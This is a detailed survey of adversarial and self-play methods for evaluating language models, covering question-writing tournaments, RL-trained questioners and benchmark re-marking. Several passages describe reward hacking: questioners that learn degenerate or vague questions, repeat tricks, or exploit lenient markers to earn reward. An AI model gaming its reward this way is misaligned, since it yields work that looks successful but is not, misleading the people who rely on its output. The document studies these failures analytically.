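QuickScope keeps a small set of templates under test. At each step it tests the template with the highest error rate so far and whichever other template could still turn out to be hardest, given how little is known about it. It also keeps adding templates, some at random and some because a statistical model predicts they will be hard. For every template it computes a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true error rate. When the bottom of that range reaches a threshold set by the user, such as 90%, QuickScope certifies the template as hard and uses the rest of its budget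 on other templates.

Five wrong answers out of five are not enough for a certificate, because a template with a true error rate of 50% produces that result about 3% of the time. For a single template, 29 wrong answers in a row are needed to be 95% confident that the error rate is above 90%, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A search over many templates needs even stricter limits.

Lundy and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, with 20,000 questions per run, then retested the highest-ranked templates. On DyVal, a collection of generated reasoning problems, and on a set of grid puzzles, the top ten templates had an average error rate above 99%. The retested error rates of all the top 100 fell within their original confidence intervals. Templates found by random sampling with the same budget had an average error rate below 98%, and some proved much easier than they had first seemed.

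A certificate rules out chance as the explanation for a model's failures, but it doesn't rule out an error in the template. If the program that fills in a template computes the wrong reference answer, the model will fail almost every time, and QuickScope will certify the template quickly.

The search also tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. On DyVal, with the threshold at 80%, it certified 81 templates, all of them arithmetic. When Lundy and colleagues penalized templates similar to those already certified, the total fell to 46, but six of these were about linear equations.

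A high error rate also does not mean that a failure is interesting. The hardest DyVal templates were mostly long chains of calculation, which raises the same doubt as the tedious programs in the SKATE tournament. QuickScope therefore lets the user choose a different target. One option divides the error rate by a measure of the problem's size, so a 90% error rate on a problem of size 3 scores 0.30, while a 99% error rate on one of size 10 scores 0.099. With this target, the search found mostly short problems, and its top ten still had an average error rate of 91.1%. Only six templates appeared in the top 100 under both targets.

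### Training the questioner

A program can also learn to write its own questions through reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Most tournaments between language models guide the questioners with prompts alone, whereas reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the questioner's weights.

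In an early study, *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) rewarded a questioner for right answers. They started with a model that reads a passage with a marked answer and writes a question to match. They then trained it further, and one of the rewards was the score that a separate question-answering system achieved on its questions. In one passage about the origins of Methodism, the marked answer was "john wesley and charles wesley", followed by "(anglicans)". A person's question for this answer asked for two founders of the United Methodist Church, while the trained questioner wrote "who in anglicans ?"

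The question barely makes sense, but the answering system can use it to work out where to look. This training raised the system's score by 3.9 points. A second reward, for text to which a language model assigns high probability, was meant to keep the questions fluent. Used alone, it led the questioner to keep repeating a stock phrase. With both rewards, human ratings of relevance fell from 3.12 to 2.75 out of 5, and ratings of fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05.

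If p is the share of attempts that the answerer gets right, the cooperative reward is p and the reversed one is

r = 1 − p.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains one model as both questioner and answerer, with a special prompt for the questioner's turn. The questioner gets a higher reward when the answerer scores lower. *J-Zero* (2026) uses separate models and rewards the questioner with 1 minus the average score that a judge model gives the answers. It also penalizes repetition, so the game isn't quite zero-sum.

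Questions that the answerer always fails earn the most under this rule. That may suit a test, but such questions are useless for training, because the answerer learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore use a reward that is highest when the answerer succeeds half the time:

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|.

| Share of attempts right | Reversed reward | Half-right reward |
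|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Some systems reward the questioner for setting tasks that are hard but not impossible. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a reward that rises as the answerer's success rate falls but turns negative if every attempt fails. With eight attempts per task, the questioner's average reward is highest when the answerer's true success rate is about 20%. At that rate, the answerer would fail all eight attempts about 17% of the time and trigger the penalty, compared with about 66% of the time at a true success rate of 5%.

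R-Zero's reward is also a poor guide for testing because it doesn't use reference answers. Instead, p is the share of attempts that agree with the answerer's most common answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, p is 100% and the questioner earns nothing. The reward therefore steers the questioner away from confident, repeatable errors, which are what a tester would most like to find. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, similarly objects that the reward measures only how confused the answerer is.

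### One round of self-play

In self-play, the questioner and answerer train in turn, each against the latest version of the other. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) notes that many such systems follow the same scheme and differ mainly in the two rewards. In R-Zero, both players start as copies of one model, and a round goes as follows:

1. The questioner writes a batch of mathematics questions, and the answerer, whose weights stay fixed for now, attempts each one ten times.
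2. The program finds the most common answer to each question and computes the half-right reward. If five attempts give 12, three give 15 and two give 9, then p is 50% and the reward is 1.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for similarity to other questions in the batch, and the questioner's weights change to favour the questions that scored well.
4. The updated questioner writes 8,000 new questions. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the answerer's ten attempts agree with the most common answer.
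5. The answerer trains on these questions and earns 1 each time it gives the answer that was most common before, and 0 otherwise.

After three rounds, the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. With questions from an untrained questioner, it reached only 45.0%, so training the questioner helped. But the score with the trained questioner fell to 46.5% in the fourth round, and a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first.

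Step 5 may be part of the reason. The program selects questions to which the answerer gives inconsistent answers, then treats the most common answer as correct. If only three of ten attempts agree, that answer is not much better than a guess, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

### Tricks, vagueness and nonsense

Without a penalty for repetition, a questioner that finds one highly rewarded question can keep asking it with small changes. Huang and colleagues group the questions in a batch by how many word sequences they share, and subtract from each question's reward the share of the batch that its group takes up. If 60 questions out of 100 are variants of one another, each loses 0.6, while a question unlike any other loses 0.01. When they removed the penalty, the answerer's average mathematics score dropped from 49.1% to 45.8%. Newer systems, including J-Zero and *Learning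 What to Practice* (2026), use the same penalty. It compares only wording, so a questioner could still repeat a trick by changing the story around it each time.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues that a sufficiently capable questioner will find a way to earn the full reward while teaching the answerer nothing useful. One way, which the paper calls tunnel vision, is to keep to a narrow kind of task at the difficulty that earns the most reward.

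Nonsensical questions are harder to penalize than repetitive ones. R-Zero gives no reward to a question without the required opening and closing tags, but this checks only the format. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter in step 4 also removes badly posed questions, because the answers to them tend to vary widely. Removing the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%, close to the untrained model's 26.3%.

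However, the filter would not catch a question with two reasonable readings. If the questioner asks how many days there are in a year on Mars, and the answerer replies 687 (Earth days) half the time and 669 (Martian days) the other half, the question earns the full reward and passes the filter. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards the questioner when several versions of the answerer disagree, but adding answerers doesn't solve the problem, because an ambiguous question can divide them just as easily.

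The questioner in Hosking and Riedel's study also went wrong because its reward depended on the reply rather than on the quality of the question. Rewarding right answers encourages questions that give the answer away, which make the answerer look better than it is. Rewarding wrong answers encourages questions that nobody could answer, which make it look worse. For example, "who in methodist ?" might send a reading system to the wrong part of the passage and earn the questioner a reward. The half-right reward encourages vague questions.

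The most direct remedy is to prevent the questioner from deciding what the facts are. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, lets the questioner ask only about events that a program has already verified, and another program screens each question before the answerer sees it. The questioner can still vary the wording, and it sees earlier questions and the answerer's success rates. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses programming tasks, so running the code determines the correct answer.

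More reliable reference answers have not always produced a better answerer. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Absolute Zero brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.4% in mathematics, below R-Zero's result. On general reasoning tests, it scored higher than R-Zero with one of the four models and lower with the other three. However, these scores measure how much the answerer learned, and a questioner can be useful for training even if its reference answers are wrong too often to use in a test.

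## Language models that write test questions for one another

Tournaments between language models include checks on the questioner to keep out wrong reference answers. In most of them, every model both writes and answers questions and gets a separate score for each, and models often rank differently on the two.

### One round of LivingArena

In LivingArena, the tournament by Chen and colleagues, a match lasts ten rounds with the same questioner and answerer throughout. Before each question, the questioner sees the current score, its own earlier questions, the opponent's full replies and the judges' verdicts. A round then goes as follows:

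1. The questioner analyses the opponent's record and picks one of six subjects: mathematics, code, natural science, the humanities and social science, language, or logic.
2. It writes a question, a derivation that others can repeat, and finally the reference answer.
3. Three outside models, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2, check the question, derivation and answer. If any of them objects, the round ends and the opponent never sees the question.
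4. Otherwise the opponent receives the question alone and answers it.
5. The same three judges compare the reply with the reference answer, and the majority decides.

The answerer's instructions tell it to guess when it doesn't know and to hide any doubt, because the questioner will look for signs of weakness. A refusal counts as an error. The results therefore can't distinguish a wrong guess from a confident error.

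In the first eight rounds, the third and fourth hits in the same subject earn less than a full point, so four hits in mathematics earn 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7 points, while two in mathematics and two in logic earn 4. Every hit in the last two rounds earns a full point.

### Results by role

The main tournament had ten models and 3,600 rounds, so each model wrote 360 questions. The table shows each questioner's average score per question.

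| Model | Hits | Rejected questions | Questioner's score | Accuracy as answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.1% | 9.7% | 0.132 | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 8.1% | 0.119 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 10.6% | 0.067 | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8% | 10.8% | −0.031 | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.3% | 13.1% | −0.078 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6% | 17.8% | −0.092 | 84.7% |
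| GPT-5.2 | 6.7% | 22.2% | −0.157 | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 20.8% | −0.175 | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1% | 20.8% | −0.178 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 30.0% | −0.256 | 91.3% |

The scores can be calculated from the other columns. Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 hits and 108 rejections, and (16 − 108)/360 = −0.256. The same calculation gives the published score for every model except GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, whose totals over 360 questions are each half a point lower than it predicts. The discount for repeated hits therefore removed only one point across the tournament, though it may also have discouraged questioners from repeating themselves.

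Opus 4.6 answered over 90% of questions correctly but came last as a questioner because the judges rejected so many of its questions. The models ran under different conditions. GPT-5.2 had its reasoning mode switched off and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the minimal setting, and both were less accurate as answerers than the other models.

Nobody has audited the judges, so some of the 358 hits may rest on false reference answers that all three judges accepted. GPT-5.5's accuracy roughly limits how many. It would normally have failed any question with a false reference answer, so at most about 1.4% of the questions it received can have had one. Models failed 11.9% of accepted questions across the tournament, so if the questions for other opponents were no worse, at most about one hit in eight came from a false reference answer. This limit doesn't cover the 83 hits from questions that GPT-5.5 wrote,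 because it never had to answer those questions.

### Testing whether weaknesses persist

One wrong answer may be a slip, so Chen and colleagues checked whether models failed again in the same subject. Each questioner played each answerer in four matches. The first two identified the subjects in which the answerer made errors, and the last two supplied new questions. When the same questioner asked about a subject with an earlier error, the answerer failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in subjects without one. When a different model wrote the new questions, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%. The ratio is at least as large with a different questioner, so the failures don't depend on one questioner's technique.

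Chen and colleagues conclude that LivingArena finds weaknesses specific to each model, but a model that was weak at everything would produce much the same pattern. Suppose one answerer fails 30% of questions in every subject and another fails 3%, and each gets three questions per subject in the first two matches. The weaker model would make at least one error in about 66% of subjects and the stronger one in about 9%, so the weaker model would account for most of the cases with an earlier error. Across both models, the failure rate on new questions would be about 27% in subjects where the model had made an earlier error and 10% in the rest, although neither model is worse at one subject than another.

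The answerers' error rates in the tournament differed by at least this much, ranging from 1.4% to 35.3%. The test is good evidence that some models reliably fail more than others. Measuring how much of the gap is due to particular subjects would require comparing subjects within each answerer.

Questioners made limited use of the weaknesses they found. After a wrong answer, the next question was on the same subject 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a right answer. When questioners returned to a subject where they had already drawn a wrong answer, they drew another on 37 of 125 questions, about three times the overall rate. They may have moved on because they were instructed to search broadly.

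### Changing the instructions and the subjects

A control experiment supports that explanation. Chen and colleagues removed the running score, the language about attacking weaknesses and the demand for ever harder questions from the questioner's instructions. Questioners then stayed in a subject after a failure 35.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% in a similar run with full instructions. The hit rate rose only slightly, from 7.4% to 8.0%, and the two rankings correlated at 0.964.

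Judging may have been stricter in these runs. With full instructions, the judges rejected 24.4% of questions, compared with 16.4% in the main tournament.

Another control tested whether models did well by steering towards their best subjects. It consisted of six tournaments, each confined to one subject:

| Subject | Hits | Accuracy of answers | Rejected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.4% | 83.8% | 23.3% |
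| Logic | 9.2% | 84.7% | 39.6% |
| Code | 9.0% | 88.1% | 24.4% |
| Language | 7.2% | 89.7% | 30.0% |
| Natural science | 4.8% | 94.2% | 18.1% |
| Humanities and social science | 1.4% | 98.3% | 14.4% |

The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.976 with one in which questioners chose their subjects freely, so the choice of subject made little difference overall. Rankings within single subjects were less consistent: GPT-5.2 came first in the humanities and ninth or tenth in all five other subjects. Since humanities questions produced so few hits, the humanities ranking depends heavily on which models avoided rejections.

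### Disagreement with other rankings

LivingArena's overall ranking agrees only weakly with rankings from other kinds of tests. Its correlation is 0.406 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and 0.314 with the fixed exam MMLU-Pro, for which only six of the models had scores. The correlation is −0.018 with Auto-Arena, where models debate and judges pick a winner. The Token Games, by contrast, agreed fairly well with conventional tests.

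Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Chatbot Arena and MMLU-Pro to the fact that LivingArena also tests question writing. But in their own figures, the correlation falls to about 0.16 with Chatbot Arena and 0.03 with MMLU-Pro when the models are ranked only by their accuracy as answerers. At least some of the disagreement must therefore come from the answering half of the test, perhaps from the uneven reasoning settings or the kinds of questions that models write.

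In an extension to 18 models, GPT-5.4 came 16th, even though it won The Token Games by a wide margin. If GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, as GPT-5.2 did in the main tournament, that could account for much of the difference.

### Harder problems in three stages

In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues have the models write all their problems before any model answers, so a questioner can't target a particular opponent. To make the problems difficult anyway, each model writes them in three stages. It first writes itself instructions for creating a hard problem in a given field, then follows them to produce a problem whose answer is a single number or formula. Finally, it rewrites the problem so that solving it takes deeper reasoning.

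Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each stage with four of the strongest questioners. Solvers failed 5.1% of problems the questioners wrote directly, 9.5% when the questioners first wrote their own instructions, and 25.0% after all three stages. Letting the solvers run code lowered the last figure only to 21.1%, so most of the added difficulty doesn't come from long calculations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one of the hardest problems, which was to count the different groups of order 2024 whose elements of odd order all lie in the commutator subgroup. Only eight models solved it. The solver has to realize that this condition forces the odd part of the group to be cyclic, of order 11 × 23, and a subgroup of order 8 to act on both factors. Counting the possible actions for each of the five groups of order 8 gives 1 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 15, the reference answer. Grok 4.20 wrote a problem on a related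 topic, which was to find the degree of a number field. Standard formulas give 3 × 6 = 18, and every model solved it.

Technical vocabulary was a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-5.2 wrote an advanced topology problem that 17 models solved, but only 11 solved its short problem about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon. The wording of the topology problem makes the required method fairly clear, while the colouring problem requires the solver to find a way to count.

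The full tournament had 19 entrants, some of them the same model at different effort settings, and 570 problems. Xu and colleagues excluded 11 problems as invalid and found that 39% of the rest were solved by every solver. Those problems don't distinguish between the solvers, so the ranking depends on the other 61%. GPT-5.4 was the best solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best questioner, and other models solved only 62.9% of its problems on average.

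Xu and colleagues argue that the test gets harder as stronger models join. At least one of the three previous leaders failed 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other 17 entrants. However, those 17 include many weak questioners, so the comparison doesn't show how much harder the new problems are than the previous leaders' own. The counts are also inconsistent, because Xu and colleagues credit the two newcomers with 275 problems although each model wrote thirty.

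GPT-5.4, the model that settled disputed problems, was also a contestant. As a check, Gemini 3.1 Pro, another contestant, reviewed 414 problems and agreed with GPT-5.4 about whether to exclude them in 97.5% of cases. They disagreed on about ten problems, which is a lot given that GPT-5.4 would have excluded only about eight of the 414 at its usual rate. So the two models often disagreed about which problems were invalid, but too few problems were in doubt to change the ratings much. On the problems they both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time.

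### When an easy question costs a point

An easy question carries no penalty for the questioner in LivingArena and only lowers its average in MathDuels. The "marbles" level of the Squid Game evaluation, in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, penalizes easy questions more heavily. Each player starts with ten chips, and each question moves one chip from the loser to the winner. The match ends when a player has no chips left or after 20 rounds. The questioner is told which model it is playing and how the previous question turned out.

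If the answerer's error rate is e, the questioner gains e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1 chips per question on average. This is positive only if the answerer fails more than half the time, and questioners seldom wrote questions that hard. Nearly all the top commercial models, which at the time included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far better as answerers than as questioners. Most of their questions tested factual knowledge.

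About ten of the 52 models reached this level in a typical tournament, and on average fewer than one of them was eliminated there. The rules may be partly responsible, because if the players take turns, two models that always answer correctly will pass the same chip back and forth and tie.

Models answered most questions correctly, but this doesn't show that they are better at answering than at asking. A question succeeds whenever the answer is wrong and fails whenever it is right, so across all matches the success rates for the two roles must add up to 100%.

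Henniger and Poesia similarly conclude from The Token Games that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. But when a proposer didn't win a round, it was usually because the opponent solved a valid puzzle, and even an excellent puzzle writer would rarely win against excellent solvers. How often models failed on their own puzzles is better evidence for the conclusion.

### Are good answerers good questioners?

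Three tournaments allow a direct comparison of the two skills. The correlation for MathDuels is calculated from its published ratings because Xu and colleagues don't report one.

| Tournament | Entrants | What the questioner's score rewards | Correlation with answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | 18 | Valid puzzles that the opponent fails | 0.81 |
| LivingArena | 10 | Hits, minus rejected questions | 0.76 |
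| MathDuels | 19 | The average difficulty of its valid problems | 0.59 |

In all three, models that answer well also tend to be good questioners. With so few entrants, the plausible range for the correlation is wide, very roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for The Token Games and 0.2 to 0.9 for the other two, so the order of the three correlations could be due to chance.

There is still reason to expect that the link between a model's score as a questioner and its answering ability is weakest in MathDuels, where a questioner can earn credit for a sound problem that it got wrong itself. DeepSeek V3.2 did this with a calculus problem for which 15 of 17 solvers found the correct answer, 1/π. The other two contests make the questioner's score depend partly on its answering ability. A questioner in The Token Games loses the round if it can't solve its own puzzle, and one in LivingArena loses a point if the judges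 find its reference answer wrong.

A small part of the correlation arises because no model plays against itself. In LivingArena, GPT-5.5's nine opponents had an average error rate of 13.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's nine opponents averaged 9.3% because they included GPT-5.5 instead of Flash-Lite. GPT-5.5 would therefore have scored more hits even if both models had written equally good questions. The actual gap was much larger. GPT-5.5 scored hits on 26% of its accepted questions, and Flash-Lite on 4%.

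Some models are far better at answering questions than at writing them, or the reverse, so an ordinary exam would be a poor guide to how well they write tests. In MathDuels, Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as a questioner, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort ranked last as a solver and eighth as a questioner. In LivingArena, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the second-highest accuracy at answering, but only about one in twenty of its questions was a hit.

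### What a questioner's score measures

Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask-E* that making a single model fail takes no skill, since an impossibly hard question is enough. Their test gives the questioner two solvers and asks for a mathematics question that exactly one of them gets right. The questioner first tries four questions on both solvers and sees summaries of their answers, then writes a final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves that question three times, and the attempt counts only if all three answers match.

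Pratt and colleagues used 20 solvers, forming 190 pairs, and gave each questioner ten sessions with every pair. The best of the five questioners, another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of sessions. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached about 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest, reached 25.2%. The weaker questioners failed mostly because their questions were easy for both solvers.

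The rule allows the weaker solver to be the one that succeeds. If two equally able solvers each have an even chance of answering a question correctly, exactly one will succeed half the time, which is more often than the best questioner managed. A good score therefore shows that a model can judge how hard a question will be for the solvers, but it is weaker evidence that the question reveals which solver is better.

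Pratt and colleagues also trained a small model only to write such questions, then tested whether it had become better at answering. Its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 44.9% on 400 olympiad-style problems. On three smaller tests, its accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.1 points. If writing questions improves problem-solving, the effect here was small.

In The Token Games, a proposer's score seems to depend mainly on how hard its puzzles are in general. Three outside models attempted the puzzles after the tournament, and their average failure rate on each proposer's puzzles had a correlation of 0.99 with that proposer's success in the duels. A proposer that won mostly by exploiting particular opponents would have done worse against these models.

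A questioner can also succeed by choosing questions that suit its own abilities. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a code-prediction tournament in which the prompts encourage models to write questions that they can answer and their rivals can't. Gould and colleagues found that models can write questions that favour themselves. In Marro and colleagues' protocol, the score also depends on finding errors in opponents' answers.

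Two questioners with similar scores may therefore be useful for different purposes. In LivingArena, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored −0.078, with 19 hits and 47 rejections, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.092, with 31 hits and 64 rejections. A developer who wants to find as many failures as possible, and can easily discard bad questions, should prefer Opus despite its lower score. If checking each question takes an expert an hour, the rejections matter more, though Opus still produced more hits per question.

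## Marking answers and turning results into ratings

A questioner's score also depends on the marker. If the marker rejects a right answer, the questioner gets credit for a failure that didn't happen. A tournament then combines thousands of these decisions into ratings, which requires further assumptions.

### Comparing a reply with the reference answer

In one problem from the physics test PHYBench, a rope holds together three identical balls of weight P on a smooth surface, and a fourth ball sits on top. The solver must find the tension in the rope. The reference answer is √6P/18, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). Both equal about 0.136P. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that PHYBench's marker nevertheless gave GPT-5.6-Sol's answer a score of zero.

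The simplest way to mark answers is exact matching, which accepts a reply only if its text is identical to the reference answer. This works for multiple-choice letters and whole numbers but not for formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways. PHYBench's marker is less strict. It scores a formula by how much editing would turn it into the reference formula, but it has still penalized a difference in form.

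A symbolic checker uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal, so a good one would accept either form of the rope's tension. Xu and colleagues use one in MathDuels, where every answer is a single number or formula. These checkers have more trouble with units, sentences and differing conventions.

A language model judge can allow for such differences, as a person would, but it can also mark a correct answer wrong. One problem in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the force between the ends of a polymer chain when they are close together. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the right formula with a minus sign to show attraction, and the model judge marked it wrong. A judge may also accept a wrong answer that sounds convincing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes this risk for several popular tests.

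Xu and colleagues combine the two methods: GPT-5.4 reviews the answers to a problem whenever the symbolic checker rejects one. In the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro described earlier, the two models picked different answers to two problems, and a check by hand found each model wrong once. Taking the most common of three attempts corrected both mistakes. But if every solver gives the same false answer as the questioner, GPT-5.4 never reviews the problem.

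### Re-marking six physics tests

Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine six physics tests to find out why models scored so low on them. For four of the tests, the physicists examined only the questions on which the original marker had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. They attributed each rejection to the model, the marker, or a fault in the test's question or reference answer. For the other two tests, they examined every question they had the expertise to judge. The scores in the table average four attempts, except for CritPt's original score, which averages five.

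| Test | Original marker | Faults in the test | Marker's errors | Model's errors | GPT-5.6-Sol's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5%, 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0%, 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | Rules and a model | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0%, 92.1% |
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | Model | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3%, 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Model | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0%, 87.2% |
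| CritPt | Published totals only | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3%, 87.5% |

The counts add up to 194 faults in the tests, 95 errors by the marker and 19 by the model, or 308 in all. The first four tests give a cleaner comparison because every case in them began with a rejected answer. Of those 250 rejections, the reviewers blamed 143 on the test, 95 on the marker and only 12 on the model.

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which used rule-based markers, 91 rejections concerned questions that the reviewers considered sound, and the model's answer was right in 88 of them. In one PRISM-Physics problem about a diver, the marker rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in details such as writing bx/m instead of (b/m)x. On the two tests that used a model judge, the reviewers found only seven wrongly rejected answers. But they didn't check accepted answers, so the study doesn't measure how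 often a judge accepted a wrong one. A model judge also produced all the corrected scores, which would be too high if that judge was lenient.

Dropping PHYBench's 13 faulty questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so almost all the gain came from better marking. But on Humanity's Last Exam, dropping 86 of the 202 questions could by itself have raised the score from 47.3% to as much as 82%, so the corrected 78.7% depends on the reviewers having been right about those 86 questions. It may also be somewhat too high, because faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol happened to pass stayed in the test.

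Better marking also changed the order of the models. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led with 46.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol was first and Fable 5 was last, less than three points behind. Most of the original 20-point gap apparently came from how the models wrote their formulas.

CritPt is harder to interpret. Its reference answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol again with tools, and it scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed problems before any wording was repaired. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70 problems. The official marker, the official answers and the reviewers' answers could each account for part of this gap. A separate review by Anthropic supports the higher figure, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on Anthropic's corrected version.

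The reviewers of the first four tests were doctoral students, who saw an AI system's preliminary review before deciding. Two of them examined 196 of the 250 rejections and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those cases they disagreed only about whether the test or the marker was at fault, but in the other 22 they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. Those 22 cases are nearly twice the final count of 12 model errors, so that count is uncertain, but even if it were several times higher, most of the rejections would still be unjustified.

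Some of the remaining errors are clearly the model's. One question asked for the sum of three numbers. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out the numbers as 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it answered 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of 192.

A marker that rejects correct answers lowers scores in any test, but in an adversarial one it also affects which questions are asked. A questioner that sees which replies the marker rejects can get more reward by asking questions whose answers can be written in many equivalent ways, even if it can't explain why those questions work.

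### When the answerer may decline

An answerer can also abstain. If the questioner scores only on wrong answers, an answerer that replies "I don't know" to everything can never lose, however little it knows. If the questioner also scores on abstentions, the answerer should always guess, because a guess might be right and a wrong one is scored the same as abstaining.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, the protocol by Marro and colleagues, counts a failure to answer as a win for the questioner. The answering model checks its own drafts and declares failure if five in a row fail its check. This happened in 78 of the 1,897 contests and produced about 12% of the questioners' wins. A model with a less careful check would have submitted the doubtful answer, and the questioner might have missed the error.

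*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ordinary tests encourage false answers in the same way. Of the ten popular tests it surveyed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It proposes a penalty for wrong answers, with the size of the penalty stated in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. An answerer that is right with probability p expects

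p − (1 − p)L

from answering, which is more than 0 only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the answerer should abstain. The paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

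The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The error rates below are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right answers, without and with the safeguard | Wrong answers, without and with the safeguard |
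|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

A developer who looks only at right answers would reject the safeguard for all four models. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every score, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 how the test scored errors and abstentions was enough on its own to raise its score to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard even when they knew the rule, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Newer models may judge their own confidence better.

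Few current tests score this way. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. Some school and university entrance exams, such as India's JEE, also penalize wrong answers. LivingArena, The Token Games and MathDuels give no credit for abstaining.

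Penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions would suit adversarial tests well. Suppose the questioner gains 3 points for a wrong answer, loses 1 for a right one and gets 0 for an abstention. Since the answerer can always keep the questioner's score at 0 by abstaining, a questioner with a positive average has shown that the answerer is overconfident, not just ignorant. Puzzles built on a secret, such as the hash of a random phrase, would gain the questioner nothing if the answerer recognized that it couldn't solve them and abstained.

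However, the answerer would have to allow for how the questioner chooses questions. Suppose the answerer is right on 80% of ordinary questions when its confidence is 80%. If the questioner tries out 100 such questions and discards half of those the answerer gets right, that leaves 40 it gets right and 20 it gets wrong. Its accuracy is now 67%, so with a penalty of 3 it should abstain on questions it would normally answer.

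### From right and wrong answers to ratings

Models' accuracy is hard to compare when they answer different questions. A model that gets 73% of easy questions right may be weaker than one that gets 50% of hard ones right. This problem arises in any tournament where the models write the questions, because no model answers its own, so the best questioner doesn't have to answer the hardest set.

The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, handles this by estimating the answerers' skill and the questions' difficulty together. If an answerer has skill s and a question has difficulty d, then

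P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s − d))).

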